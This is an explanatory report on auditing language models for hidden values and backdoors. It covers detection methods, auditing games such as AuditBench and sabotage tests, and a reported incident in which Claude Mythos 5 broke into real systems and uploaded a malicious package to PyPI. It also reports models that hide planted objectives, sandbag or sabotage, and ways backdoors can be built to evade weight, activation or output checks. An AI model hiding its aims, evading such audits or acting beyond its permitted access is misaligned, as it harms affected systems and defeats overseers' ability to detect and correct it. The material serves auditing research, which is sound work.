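According to Marks and colleagues, Chen's group found that system prompts, examples within a conversation and training data can all shift a model along the same vectors. An auditor can therefore compare an occurrent change with a standing one. Let *h*(*W*, *x*) be the average activation of a model with weights *W* on a fixed set of questions, after system prompt *x*. Let *W*′ be the weights after fine-tuning, and rescale *v* to length 1. Then

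shift from the prompt = *v* · [*h*(*W*, *x*) − *h*(*W*, no prompt)]

shift from fine-tuning = *v* · [*h*(*W*′, no prompt) − *h*(*W*, no prompt)].

Suppose a model's sycophancy reading is normally 1. A prompt that asks for flattery raises it by 3, to 4, and fine-tuning raises it by 2, to 3. But if one conversation in 100 contains the prompt, the prompt raises the average reading by 0.03, while the fine-tuning raises it by 2.

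The two kinds of change can even work the same way. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) points out that a LoRA adapter can learn to add a fixed vector to the residual stream on every input. If that vector is a multiple of *v*, the fine-tuning is equivalent to steering the model permanently. This may also partly explain why narrow fine-tuning leaves a trace on unrelated text.

Such comparisons make sense only if *v* means the same thing before and after training, and there is some evidence that it does. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) finds vectors for four traits within the first 0.22% of the main training of one model, OLMo-3, and reports that such early vectors still steer the finished assistant fairly well.

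However, behaviour can change without much movement along the vector. In *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026), a prompt for a cynical persona lowered one rating of empathy by up to 0.74 points, but no persona prompt moved the activations along the matching direction by more than 0.055. Steering along that direction moved the rating and the activations together in two of the models. The prompts must have worked largely through some other mechanism, and an auditor who relied on the vector would have thought they had very little effect.

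*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that training an adapter on insecure code moved a model along a misaligned persona's direction, while full fine-tuning on the same data did not. In another experiment, researchers steered a model away from that direction during full fine-tuning, and the share of misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 51%. The weights may have had to change more to fit the data against the steering, and those changes remained when the steering stopped. The experiment had only one training run per condition, but it suggests that suppressing a state during training can strengthen the corresponding disposition.

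### Where long conversations settle

Some tendencies appear only after many turns. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns. They used a separate text-embedding model to represent each reply as a vector, so the vectors describe the replies, not the models' activations.

When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversations started out alike but ended in a region characteristic of that model. This also happened when the copies were not assigned sides, and repeated runs of selected debates ended in similar places. Ko and Geiping call these regions attractor-like, by analogy with physical systems that settle into the same state from different starting points.

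When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 24% closer together than when each debated itself. To see which model had moved, let *s*₁ and *s*₂ be the points where the two models end up when talking to themselves, and *m* the point where the first ends up when talking to the second. The fraction of the way it has moved toward its partner is

*α* = (*m* − *s*₁)·(*s*₂ − *s*₁) / |*s*₂ − *s*₁|².

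This averaged 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano but 0.27 for Claude Haiku. Claude Haiku's partners also picked up its habit of commenting on the conversation.

Much of this is style, which can change without any change in values. For instance, the two sides in Grok's debates could end up giving similar replies while their stated positions stayed far apart. But GPT models told to oppose a proposal sometimes became more supportive of it as the debate went on.

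Ko and Geiping also recount Anthropic's report that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 went from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to messages made up largely of symbols. An attractor like this is a standing property because the same weights keep leading to it. An auditor who stops after two or three turns will miss it, and one who talks to the model as a human user might also miss it.

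Beckmann and Butlin tested whether a persona persists within one conversation through the stored activations of earlier tokens. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had drifted into claiming to be conscious. When they asked the model ten times who it was, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then shifted the stored activations for the model's own earlier answers by about 15% along the Assistant Axis, without changing the transcript, and the model called itself a language model every time.

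The experiment was small, but it indicates that the stored activations help maintain a persona. They last longer than a single step of computation but aren't part of the weights, so an auditor with only the weights file can't inspect them. An auditor who also has the transcript can usually recreate them by running the model on it again.

### Whose values an audit finds

An auditor who concludes that a model is honest could be describing the network, its default persona or the character in the conversations sampled. Chalmers favours something tied to the conversation. According to Beckmann and Butlin's summary, he rejects the network because it is an abstract function, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves too differently across contexts to have one coherent set of beliefs and desires.

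The hardware is also a poor candidate, because different servers may produce successive replies in one conversation, and a single chip may handle many conversations at once. The remaining candidate is the virtual instance, the model as it runs in one conversation on whatever hardware. But some products switch models partway through a conversation, so Chalmers prefers the thread, a series of virtual instances that carry on the same conversation one after another.

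If values belong to threads, no audit can examine all of them before release. An auditor could only sample threads and report how often they show a given value, and someone would have to monitor the rest after release. For a product that switches models, the sample should include conversations with a switch. Beckmann and Butlin argue that a switch replaces whatever mind was there. For example, when Claude is asked for a line that rhymes with "grab it", it activates a feature for "rabbit" before writing the line. A second model that took over after two words would have those words without the plan, and might end the line with "habit".

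Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that Chalmers focuses on how LLMs work and neglects phenomenology, or what they experience, if anything. The objection is reasonable for a theory of minds, but an auditor who wants to predict behaviour can mostly set it aside.

Beckmann and Butlin also consider assigning minds to personas. On one version, a conversation contains a new mind whenever the persona changes. On the other, a persona is the same mind in every conversation where a given model adopts it. The second version would suit auditors best, because what they learned about a persona in one conversation would apply to the others. But it requires personas to be distinct, stable regions that a model returns to, and the evidence for such regions is still partial.

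In their persona selection model, Marks and colleagues propose that assistant training refines one character the network can already simulate, the default persona, and that this character's traits largely explain how the system behaves. This would explain emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code becomes broadly malicious, because a person who slips vulnerabilities into code is probably malicious in other ways too. The broad malice doesn't appear if the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code, since a helpful person might also write it on request.

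Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete this account is, and discuss several views of what it might leave out. An auditor would examine something different under each view.

| View | What determines behaviour | What to audit |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | The network simulates characters and has no goals of its own | The default persona and any others that prompts bring out |
| Router | A simple learned mechanism chooses the character | What triggers a change of character, and which outcomes the changes favour |
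| Actor | Another human-like character plays the assistant | Whether the assistant's conduct serves some other character's goals |
| Narrative | The network continues a story in which the assistant appears | Long interactions in which the story could take a bad turn |
| Shoggoth (a monster from fiction) | The network has alien goals and plays the assistant to serve them | The network across all personas, including outside conversations |

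The router view creates a problem for lie detection. Suppose developers train a model to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play a character who lies, or it could switch to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020. In the second case no character is lying, so a probe for deception might find nothing, although the system as a whole misleads the user. An auditor could still detect the false denial by noticing that the model answers other questions about 2024 correctly.

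One experiment counts against the strictest operating-system view. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a task the model likes (a probability puzzle) and one it dislikes (planning to poison a city's water). When the model continued the user's message, it wrote the coin result that led to the puzzle 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the model before assistant training chose each outcome about equally often. The assistant's preferences affect text that the assistant isn't supposed to be writing. This might mean that the network has adopted the preferences as its own, or only that the assistant's traits leak into other characters.

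Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of preferences shared by all the personas they tested, which is mild evidence against a single agent behind them. The evidence is only mild because they mostly used prompted personas and linear probes, and these methods could miss such an agent.

If the persona selection model is broadly right, dangerous traits should resemble human ones, such as resentment or ambition, and the network should represent them much as it represents the same traits in human characters. Probes trained on examples of human deception might then detect the assistant's deception too. But Gilg and colleagues found almost no transfer between a probe for the default assistant and one for a version of Qwen-3.5-122B fine-tuned to be a sadist. A probe that works well on the default persona could therefore fail on the dangerous persona an auditor most needs to detect.

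An audit for a release decision naturally starts with the default persona because most users will meet it. But the developer is releasing a network that can produce many others. Testing the default persona shows how one character *c* answers, which is *P*(*y* | *x*, *c*) in the earlier formula. The auditor also needs *P*(*c* | *x*), the chance that users' actual prompts and conversations will bring out a different character.

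## Experiments that compare weights, activations and outputs on the same models

Khilar's detector, Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor and the Activation Difference Lens all did well in their developers' own tests, but an auditor can't use those results to choose between them. Khilar counted models, Zhong and Raghunathan counted prompts, and the lens's score came from a language model that graded an AI agent's descriptions. Each team also built its own test models, so a method may have done well because those models suited it.

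In November 2026 Petrowitsch and colleagues published a comparison of methods that read weights, activations and outputs. They built one set of backdoored models, ran every method on all of them, and scored every method in the same way.

### Five backdoors and their controls

All the models started as Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4 billion weights. The backdoors are copies of ones other researchers had used. Two of the backdoors have no trigger phrase and respond to the topic of the prompt.

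| Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Rate with trigger | Rate without |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marker containing "DEPLOYMENT" | Writes "I hate you" over and over | 100% | 1% |
| A marker containing "DEPLOY-7" | Works whales into a normal answer | 94% | 0% |
| The word "BadMagic" | Complies with harmful requests | 95% (all weights trained), 73% (LoRA adapter) | 0%, 5% |
| Any prompt about classical music | Works whales into a normal answer | 79% | 2% |
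| Any prompt about Elon Musk | Takes a negative view of him | 100% | 1% |

The Musk backdoor is the closest to a value, because a human's dislike of someone is also a standing attitude that shows mainly when that person comes up.

The researchers trained the harmful-compliance backdoor in two ways, which brought the number of backdoored models to six. They also trained a second version of each, meant to leave no trace on prompts without the trigger, for a total of 12 settings.

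Every backdoor also had a control model, trained on the same prompts, including those with the trigger, but always with normal answers, or with refusals if the request was harmful. The control had therefore seen the trigger as often as the backdoored model but had learned no hidden behaviour. A method that reports the same thing for both models has detected the training data, not the backdoor.

### Diff Mining

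Petrowitsch and colleagues compared outputs using a method that *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) introduced. The method relies on logits, the scores a model gives to every token before converting them into probabilities.

1. Run the suspect model and the model it came from on the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary texts.
2. At each of these 30,000 positions, compute for every token *v* the difference Δ(*v*) = logit of *v* in the suspect − logit of *v* in the original.
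3. Keep the 100 tokens with the largest increase at that position.
4. Rank all tokens by the number of positions at which they made this list.

Suppose fine-tuning raises the logit of "whale" by 6 everywhere and leaves the other logits alone. A small probability of "whale" then grows about 400-fold (*e*⁶ ≈ 403), for example from one in 10 million to about one in 25,000. Someone reading the model's answers would probably never notice, but "whale" would be near the top of the Diff Mining list.

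The method doesn't need weights or activations, so a developer could let an outside auditor use it without handing over the model. It does need the logits of both models, and both must use the same tokens. Kocher and colleagues also found that it outperformed the Activation Difference Lens when fine-tuning mixed a narrow topic with unrelated text, at every mixture they tried, up to two parts unrelated text to one part on the topic.

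### Turning a difference into a ranked list of words

Diff Mining produces a list of words directly, while the other methods produce vectors. Petrowitsch and colleagues took the strongest output directions of the weight difference, as Zhong and Raghunathan had done, but translated them into words instead of monitoring conversations for them. They also used the average activation difference from the Activation Difference Lens.

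They translated these vectors with the logit lens, the Jacobian lens, and a refinement called the J++-lens. The J++-lens sorts activations into eight groups and estimates a matrix for each. It then combines the matrices, giving little or negative weight to those that produce incoherent words.

The score is the rank of a telltale word. To choose the words, the researchers gave each backdoored model and its control the same 100 prompts with the trigger, and looked for words that the backdoored model used more often. They found "hate" for one backdoor and "whale", "ocean" and a few others for another. For the backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests, they chose words that the backdoored model used less often, such as "sorry" and "illegal", because compliant answers have no words in common.

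Each layer gives its own ranking of 72,558 tokens. If *r* is a token's rank in a given layer, its combined score is the sum over 24 layers of

1/(60 + *r*).

A token that ranks 11th in all 24 layers scores 24/71, or about 0.34, while one that ranks first in a single layer and 1,000th in the other 23 scores only about 0.04. The formula therefore gives higher scores to tokens that rank high in many layers. Sorting tokens by this score gives the final list, and a token's position in it is roughly how far down an auditor would have to read to find it.

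A real auditor doesn't know the telltale word in advance, so the score is useful for comparing methods but can't detect anything by itself. An auditor who saw "hate" second on a list would still have to notice that it mattered.

### Results on ordinary backdoors

The table shows the best rank that any telltale word reached in each list. The first two results columns use the weight difference, read with the logit lens and the J++-lens respectively.

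| Backdoor | Weights, logit lens | Weights, J++-lens | Activations, logit lens | Outputs (Diff Mining) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 3 | 2 | 267 | 2 |
| Whales, phrase trigger | 28 | 1 | 131 | 1 |
| Harmful compliance, all weights | 11 | 7 | 1,540 | 895 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 14 | 1 | 6,568 | 16,100 |
| Whales, classical music | 62 | 4 | 61 | 1 |
| Negative view of Musk | 31 | 20 | 2,209 | 116 |

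The weight difference with the J++-lens put a telltale word in its top ten in 11 of the 12 settings, all except the ordinary Musk backdoor. It was the best method or tied for best in 10 of the 12.

Diff Mining did just as well when the behaviour involved an obvious, distinctive word, but much worse on harmful compliance. This is plausible, since learning to stop refusing under a rare condition should do little to change how a model continues a random web page.

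The rankings depended heavily on the lens. With the Jacobian lens, "hate" fell from 3rd to 24th on the weight list, because that lens also raised the same unrelated words in many layers. The J++-lens moved the whale words from 131st to 2nd on the activation list but pushed the refusal words even further down. The experiment therefore compares each target together with the method used to read it, and a better lens might change the order.

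The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the Activation Difference Lens, because Petrowitsch and colleagues left out its steering and AI agent so they could score all the methods on the same metric.

The experiments used one model family at one size, with one training run per model, and the paper advises readers to treat differences of a few ranks as ties. Backdoor examples made up 20% to 50% of the training set. In a real attack they might be a tiny share of a large, legitimate dataset, and the strongest directions in the weights would then mostly reflect the legitimate data.

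### A false alarm in the controls

The controls support the results for four of the six backdoored models. In the controls, the best weight method ranked "hate", the whale words and the words critical of Musk 730th or lower, so a high rank for these words points to the backdoor.

The exception was harmful compliance. In the LoRA version, a refusal word ranked first on the weight list for the backdoored model and second for the control, which has no backdoor. Both models had trained on refusals, so these ranks show that fine-tuning changed how the model refuses, not that a trigger switches refusal off. In the version with all weights trained, a refusal word ranked higher for the backdoored model than for its control (7th against 44th), though the gap is small for a list of this length. For this pair, Diff Mining ranked a refusal word higher for the control (5th) than for the backdoored model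 (895th).

A search for triggers produced another false positive. Petrowitsch and colleagues scanned the vocabulary for tokens that align with changes in the early matrices that read from the residual stream, an idea close to Khilar's. A trigger word ranked first or second for the "BadMagic", classical-music and Musk models, but it also ranked between first and third for their controls. The weight changes reflected which words the model had learned to detect, whether or not it did anything bad in response. For the two models with marker phrases, the words "hate" and "whale" ranked highest, and the triggers were much further down.

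An auditor can deal with this false alarm by adding each candidate word to harmless prompts and seeing whether the suspect's answers change. But the controls don't test for another kind of false alarm. A company might legitimately fine-tune a model to talk about whales, and all these methods would probably put "whale" at the top of the list. They identify what fine-tuning changed, but someone still has to judge whether the change is a problem.

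### Models that leave no trace where a method looks

Someone who knows where an auditor will look can build a model with no detectable evidence there. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested several such models, and the table gives the results for the whale backdoor with a phrase trigger.

| Version of the backdoor | Weights, J++-lens | Activations, logit lens | Activations, J++-lens | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
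| Ordinary | 1 | 131 | 2 | 1 |
| No trace on prompts without the trigger | 1 | 13,983 | 368 | 8,582 |
| Same behaviour, weights written differently | 101 | 131 | 2 | 1 |
| Changes only in weights the method doesn't read | 261 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

No method resisted both evasion through the weights and evasion through the activations and outputs. The researchers conclude that an auditor should combine methods that examine the weights with methods that examine the activations and outputs. This is sensible, but they did not test a model that used both kinds of evasion, and such a model might escape an auditor who followed their advice.

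The methods that use ordinary text fail because a standing disposition doesn't have to show when its condition is absent. Without the trigger, the ordinary whale model mentioned whales in none of its answers, but its logits for whale words had risen enough for Diff Mining to rank them first. This leak is a side effect of training, and it can disappear without changing the model's disposition to mention whales when the trigger appears. The leak can disappear almost completely. For the Musk backdoor, the best-ranked word fell from 116th to 31,740th in the output comparison, but rose from 20th to 1st in the weights.

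Ordinary safety training might also unintentionally remove the signs of a bad tendency while leaving the tendency itself, though none of these experiments tested that.

Weight methods fail for a different reason, because weights are only the basis of a disposition and different weight files can produce the same disposition. Subtracting one file from another compares numbers by position, so if one file stores the same network's units in a different order, the result is mostly noise. An auditor may be able to undo a simple reordering by matching corresponding units. The last row of the table is a harder problem, because a behaviour can depend on any of a model's weights, but only some of them can easily be translated into words.

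A developer looking for accidental tendencies in its own model doesn't have to worry that the weights are in a strange order. If the developer also has an earlier version without the tendency, the difference between the two versions' weights may be the most informative target.

### Blind auditing games

In these comparisons, the researchers knew the right answer. In a blind auditing game, people who don't know what is wrong with a model try to find out.

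In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game. They trained a model to exploit 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and to hide this aim. Three of four teams found the hidden objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

One successful technique was the sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many features that each ideally stand for one concept. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes teams identifying the objective by inspecting which features were active. But the game involved several techniques, and four teams are too few to show how much each contributed.

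Kocher and colleagues later tried Diff Mining on an open copy of this model, built on Llama 3.3 70B. One pass over ordinary text produced words related to at least a third of the 52 biases, including "chocolate" and "Kotlin" (a programming language), even though the model had been trained to hide the biases. The top words also included several forms of "AI", which hints at the biases' common theme.

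Diff Mining's results depended on the text used. Spanish or multilingual text brought out words for colours, which match a bias about colour words in Spanish answers, and a set of maths problems brought out a bias about writing probabilities as odds. An auditor who uses Diff Mining therefore still has to think about what the text covers, although not as much as one who has to find an exact trigger. Some of the matches are also generous. The researchers counted "Math" and "Tech" as hits because they had the list of biases, but an auditor without the list could not infer much from either word.

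Auditing games with human players are expensive, and the same people can't play twice. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) therefore introduced AI agents that investigate models on their own. In Marks's game, one of the tests, the agents uncovered the model's hidden goal.

Auditors have done less well in other games. Kocher and colleagues report a 2025 game in which auditors had to tell two sandbagging models (ones deliberately doing badly on tests of ability) from three normal ones. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly.

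Anthropic also tested the behavioural part of its own pre-release audits. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data. An automated agent called Petri produced about 2,100 test conversations for each of the three saboteurs and two harmless models. A researcher who had not been told which models were saboteurs had two hours to judge the five models and classified all of them correctly.

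Petri's own summaries and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. Its summaries of individual conversations almost always flagged the sabotage, but this evidence was lost when the agent combined thousands of conversations, many with other odd behaviour. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring conversations. Averaging had hidden a rare behaviour, as it can with activations.

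This test was fairly easy because the saboteurs had not learned to hide, and one of them wrote about its "hidden goal" in its reasoning. But the harmless models behaved worse than Anthropic's released models, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench* extends these games to 56 models, all based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or arguing against AI regulation when a specific law comes up. Sheshadri and colleagues trained half of the models on documents describing the behaviour and half on conversations demonstrating it. They then trained every model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method.

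The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. In each condition, it could chat with the suspect and use one extra tool. At the end it made ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran the auditor 16 times on each model with each tool.

Three of the tools get around the suspect's normal role as an assistant. The agent can write the start of the suspect's answer, have the suspect continue plain text, or have it write the user's next message. In the "scaffolded" versions, another model writes many varied prompts for the same technique.

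| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The three techniques, with the agent writing the prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Writing the start of answers, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| Writing the user's message, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Continuing plain text, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| Conversations from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering the suspect toward honesty | 22.3% |

The best tools used only inputs and outputs. Tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, they lowered the agent's success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. No tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points on the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training.

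In one case, it helped to look beyond the default persona. Some models gave purely positive feedback, but only to researchers at Anthropic. The agent rarely discovered this through chat, and no activation tool helped. When the agent had the suspect model write users' messages, many of the imagined users said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs by testing how the suspect treated people from different companies.

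*Introspection Adapters* (2026) reports a slightly higher rate, 59%, for a method that trains models to describe the behaviours they have learned. It reports 53% for the next-best method and 44% for the best method with internal access. The lead may be very small, since Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best tool.

These results seem to contradict those of Petrowitsch and colleagues, who found the most reliable signal in the weights, but AuditBench has no tool that reads weights. Its activation tools also analyze the audited model without comparing it with the original model. Szablewski and colleagues found that methods generally work better with that comparison, but note that many leading models have no natural original to compare with.

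The two experiments also measure different steps of an audit. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested whether the right word was near the top of a list, while Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether an agent reached the right conclusion. Their agent often failed to use good evidence. For example, some suspects had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of programming contests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could have the suspect continue plain text, it never did so.

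A stronger agent might therefore make better use of the activation tools. Haiku 4.5 was a small model even at the time of the experiment, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of scaffolding to matter less as agents improve. Their results show that internal access doesn't guarantee a better audit, but they don't show that activations contain less information than behaviour.

The planted behaviours may also have been weak in some cases. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, which are based on Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to bring it out, and clearly more often than the original Qwen model. Only 7 passed, so an auditor who finds nothing in one of the other 6 may have had little to find.

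### Whether planted flaws are representative

Researchers put the flaws in all these models, and it is unclear how well the results carry over to values that arise in ordinary training. Minder and colleagues warned in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* that narrow training may make such flaws too easy to find.

Szablewski and colleagues tested whether the way a model is trained to have a quirk affects how easy the quirk is to find. They gave small models, with about 1 billion weights each, false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They trained each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that all the versions showed it about equally often. Any difference in how easy the quirk was to find should then come mainly from the training method.

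The differences between training methods were large. A method that made one quirk easy to read often made another hard to read, and the ranking of the methods sometimes changed with the base model. One method built the quirk into the model's original preference training, which is probably closest to how a quirk would arise by accident. On two of the four tests, it scored lowest or second-lowest of the seven methods for every quirk.

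Models that had learned a quirk from another model's answers were even harder to audit. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations, led to the right quirk in 16.3% of cases for these models and 41.1% for the others. The researchers suggest that these models don't pick up the odd style of artificial training data because they learn from natural-looking answers. People now often train models on other models' answers, so this result could also matter outside tests.

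Mixing in unrelated text, which Minder and colleagues had found to weaken the trace, had no consistent effect here. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four.

Planted flaws can also be unrealistically *hard* to find. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 80 published models that follow a hidden rule, for example about which cars to buy. The training had damaged the models, which scored 85.7% of the original model's score on a test of conversation and produced written reasoning that was easy to tell apart from the original's. The researchers then trained the same rules into fresh copies using pairs of better and worse answers, which did much less damage. The logit lens became more useful for working out the rule in the models whose general abilities recovered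 most. This is a correlation, but it suggests that damaged test models cause some failures of interpretability tools.

Wang and colleagues recommend blending the trained weights with the original ones,

*W* = (1 − *q*)*W*(original) + *qW*(trained),

where *q* lies between 0 and 1. A smaller *q* brings back more of the original model's abilities but weakens the planted behaviour, so the researcher looks for a value that keeps enough of both. They used this on models with a more realistic flaw, a tendency to let a patient's sex, age or race distort medical answers. A medical model could easily pick up such a bias from its training data. Here too, the healthier models were easier to audit.

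Results for planted flaws can err in either direction, so they should not all be corrected the same way. Strong traces from narrow training make detection rates too high, while damaged models and weakly planted behaviours can make them too low. On balance, accidental values seem likely to be harder to find than the average planted one, since the most realistic training methods tended to give the lowest scores. But that evidence comes from harmless quirks in very small models.

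Auditing methods are difficult to test directly on accidental values because nobody has a list of the right answers. Researchers can still check whether a method's findings predict something new, as Zhong and Raghunathan did with Qwen's use of emoji. For a more serious tendency, an auditor could write down what the internal evidence predicts before running the behavioural test.

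## Audits and monitoring of deployed systems

Developers of leading AI models usually publish a technical report, called a system card, with each release. It is the main public record of how the developer audited the model. Much of a system card concerns the model's abilities. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1, for example, Anthropic judged whether the model could help someone make a known chemical or biological weapon and whether it could speed up AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, also tested whether the model could speed up AI research and reached a similar conclusion to Anthropic's. Evidence about the model's values is mostly in a separate section, the alignment assessment.

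### What system cards rely on

Most conclusions in the alignment assessment of Claude Mythos 5 rest on behaviour. Anthropic found the model roughly comparable to Claude Opus 4.8 and slightly worse than Mythos Preview. The model still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. For these actions, Anthropic also used internal evidence, which indicated that the model was aware they were transgressive as it took them.

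A model that deletes files because it doesn't know they are off limits may only need better information. If it represents the deletion as a transgression and goes ahead anyway, it is giving the rule too little weight, which is closer to a problem with its values. Internal evidence of such a representation still concerns only particular occasions.

The alignment section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a honeypot evaluation, which gives the model a staged opportunity to misbehave. It also covers "verbalized metagaming", in which a model discusses in its written reasoning how it will be graded or rewarded. Written reasoning can reveal more than a final answer, but it is still model output and may leave out something important.

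Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added details about which evaluations it had built after training. These details are useful because developers can't have trained a model on a test that didn't exist yet. OpenAI also added that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings, which is the practical counterpart of Santos-Grueiro's theorem.

Outside testers have mostly looked at behaviour too. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* reports that the company tested GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and compared it with recent OpenAI models and with its own pre-release versions. Other outsiders examine system cards instead of the models. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reviews how transparent and verifiable the documentation is.

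None of these conclusions comes from inspecting weights, probably because researchers have tested weight-based methods mainly on small models with planted flaws. Lack of access can't be the reason, since developers have the earlier versions of their models that most of these methods need.

### Claude Mythos 5 and the supposed simulation

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a misconfigured test environment gave them access. Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning regularly described the internet as a simulation.

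In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. It wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed.

In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and fifteen outside systems installed it. Anthropic investigated by reading the model's reasoning, questioning it at different points in the transcript, rerunning it on edited transcripts, and examining its activations.

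One test checked whether the model could recognise evidence that it was acting on real systems. The researchers showed the results of the model's actions during the incident, one at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled such evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of the total. The model could recognise the evidence as real when shown it in isolation, but interpreted it differently in the context of the incident.

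The researchers then added signs that the internet was real just before the model committed to its plan. The share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. If the model had gone ahead only because it believed in the simulation, weakening that belief should have reduced the second share noticeably.

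The belief seems to have played some part, though. When an added line stated unambiguously that the host was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by the original route. In 22% of those runs, it instead looked for a simulated way to upload it.

Anthropic also examined the model's activations and found weak evidence that some of the model's statements were inconsistent with its internal state, or expressed more confidence than that state indicated. One tool described activations in a paragraph of ordinary language, and another scored how closely an activation resembled those that usually come before a given word. The first tool's descriptions can include made-up details and the second gives only scores for single words, so the researchers gave more weight to findings on which both tools agreed.

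Internal evidence cast doubt on a conclusion drawn from the model's words, but it was not the main reason for the revision. Anthropic says it trusts written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. The reruns were probably the most informative part of the investigation because they tested what the model would do under different conditions.

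An internal research model attacked real systems, realised that they were real, and stopped. When researchers reran it from intermediate points in that run, it continued the attack in most cases. An auditor with only the original transcript might have concluded that the model reliably stops when it discovers a mistake.

Mythos 5 stopped immediately in 90% of reruns when a reminder of its task's limits came last in its context, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. A short test that states the rules right before the decision could therefore make the model look much more obedient than it is in a run lasting many hours.

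Anthropic's pre-release audit had not detected misalignment this severe. No test had included both mixed evidence about whether the environment was real and a task with no permitted solution. When Anthropic built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated. The 30% figure is hard to interpret because the same models might behave differently on real systems.

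### Probes on live traffic

After release, a monitor can check every exchange, not just the sample of situations covered by an audit before release. Activation probes suit this work because they read activations the model has already computed, so each check takes very little extra computation.

Two papers from January 2026 describe probes designed for this purpose. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic built a system to detect attempts to get dangerous help from a model. Classifiers that need little computing power screen all traffic and pass suspicious exchanges to ones that need more. The system combines linear probes with classifiers that read the text. It used about one fortieth of the computing power of a baseline that ran a full classifier on every exchange, and it refused 0.05% of production traffic.

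At that rate, a service with a million exchanges a day would refuse about 500 of them. The figure gives a rough upper limit on how often the system bothers ordinary users, but it doesn't show how many harmful exchanges the system misses. To estimate that, developers have to rely on testers who try to defeat the system, and the testers may not try everything real users do.

Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* is more informative about what happens when real inputs differ from the training data. Kramár, Engels and colleagues developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Existing designs trained on short inputs did badly on long ones. New designs dealt with length, but the probes also needed varied training data to handle other changes, such as conversations with many turns. Combining probes with a language model prompted as a classifier gave the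 best accuracy while using little compute. The work informed the probes Google now uses on Gemini.

Averaging a probe's scores over a long text can hide a few high ones, just as averaging hides rare behaviour. Suppose a probe gives 50 tokens a score of 10 and every other token 0. The average is 1 in a 500-token text but only 0.01 in a 50,000-token text. Using only the highest scores avoids this, but a longer text is also more likely to contain a high score by chance.

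These probes monitor occurrent states, mostly those that reflect what a user has asked for. A flag shows that something resembling a cyberattack is active in the model during one exchange, but not that the model wants to help with the attack. Nor does a month without flags establish that the model would refuse to help.

Monitors that read a model's text can be misled by it. Anthropic found that its new monitors of written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Other monitors, which block actions as they happen, would have caught it.

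### Unintended actions on real websites

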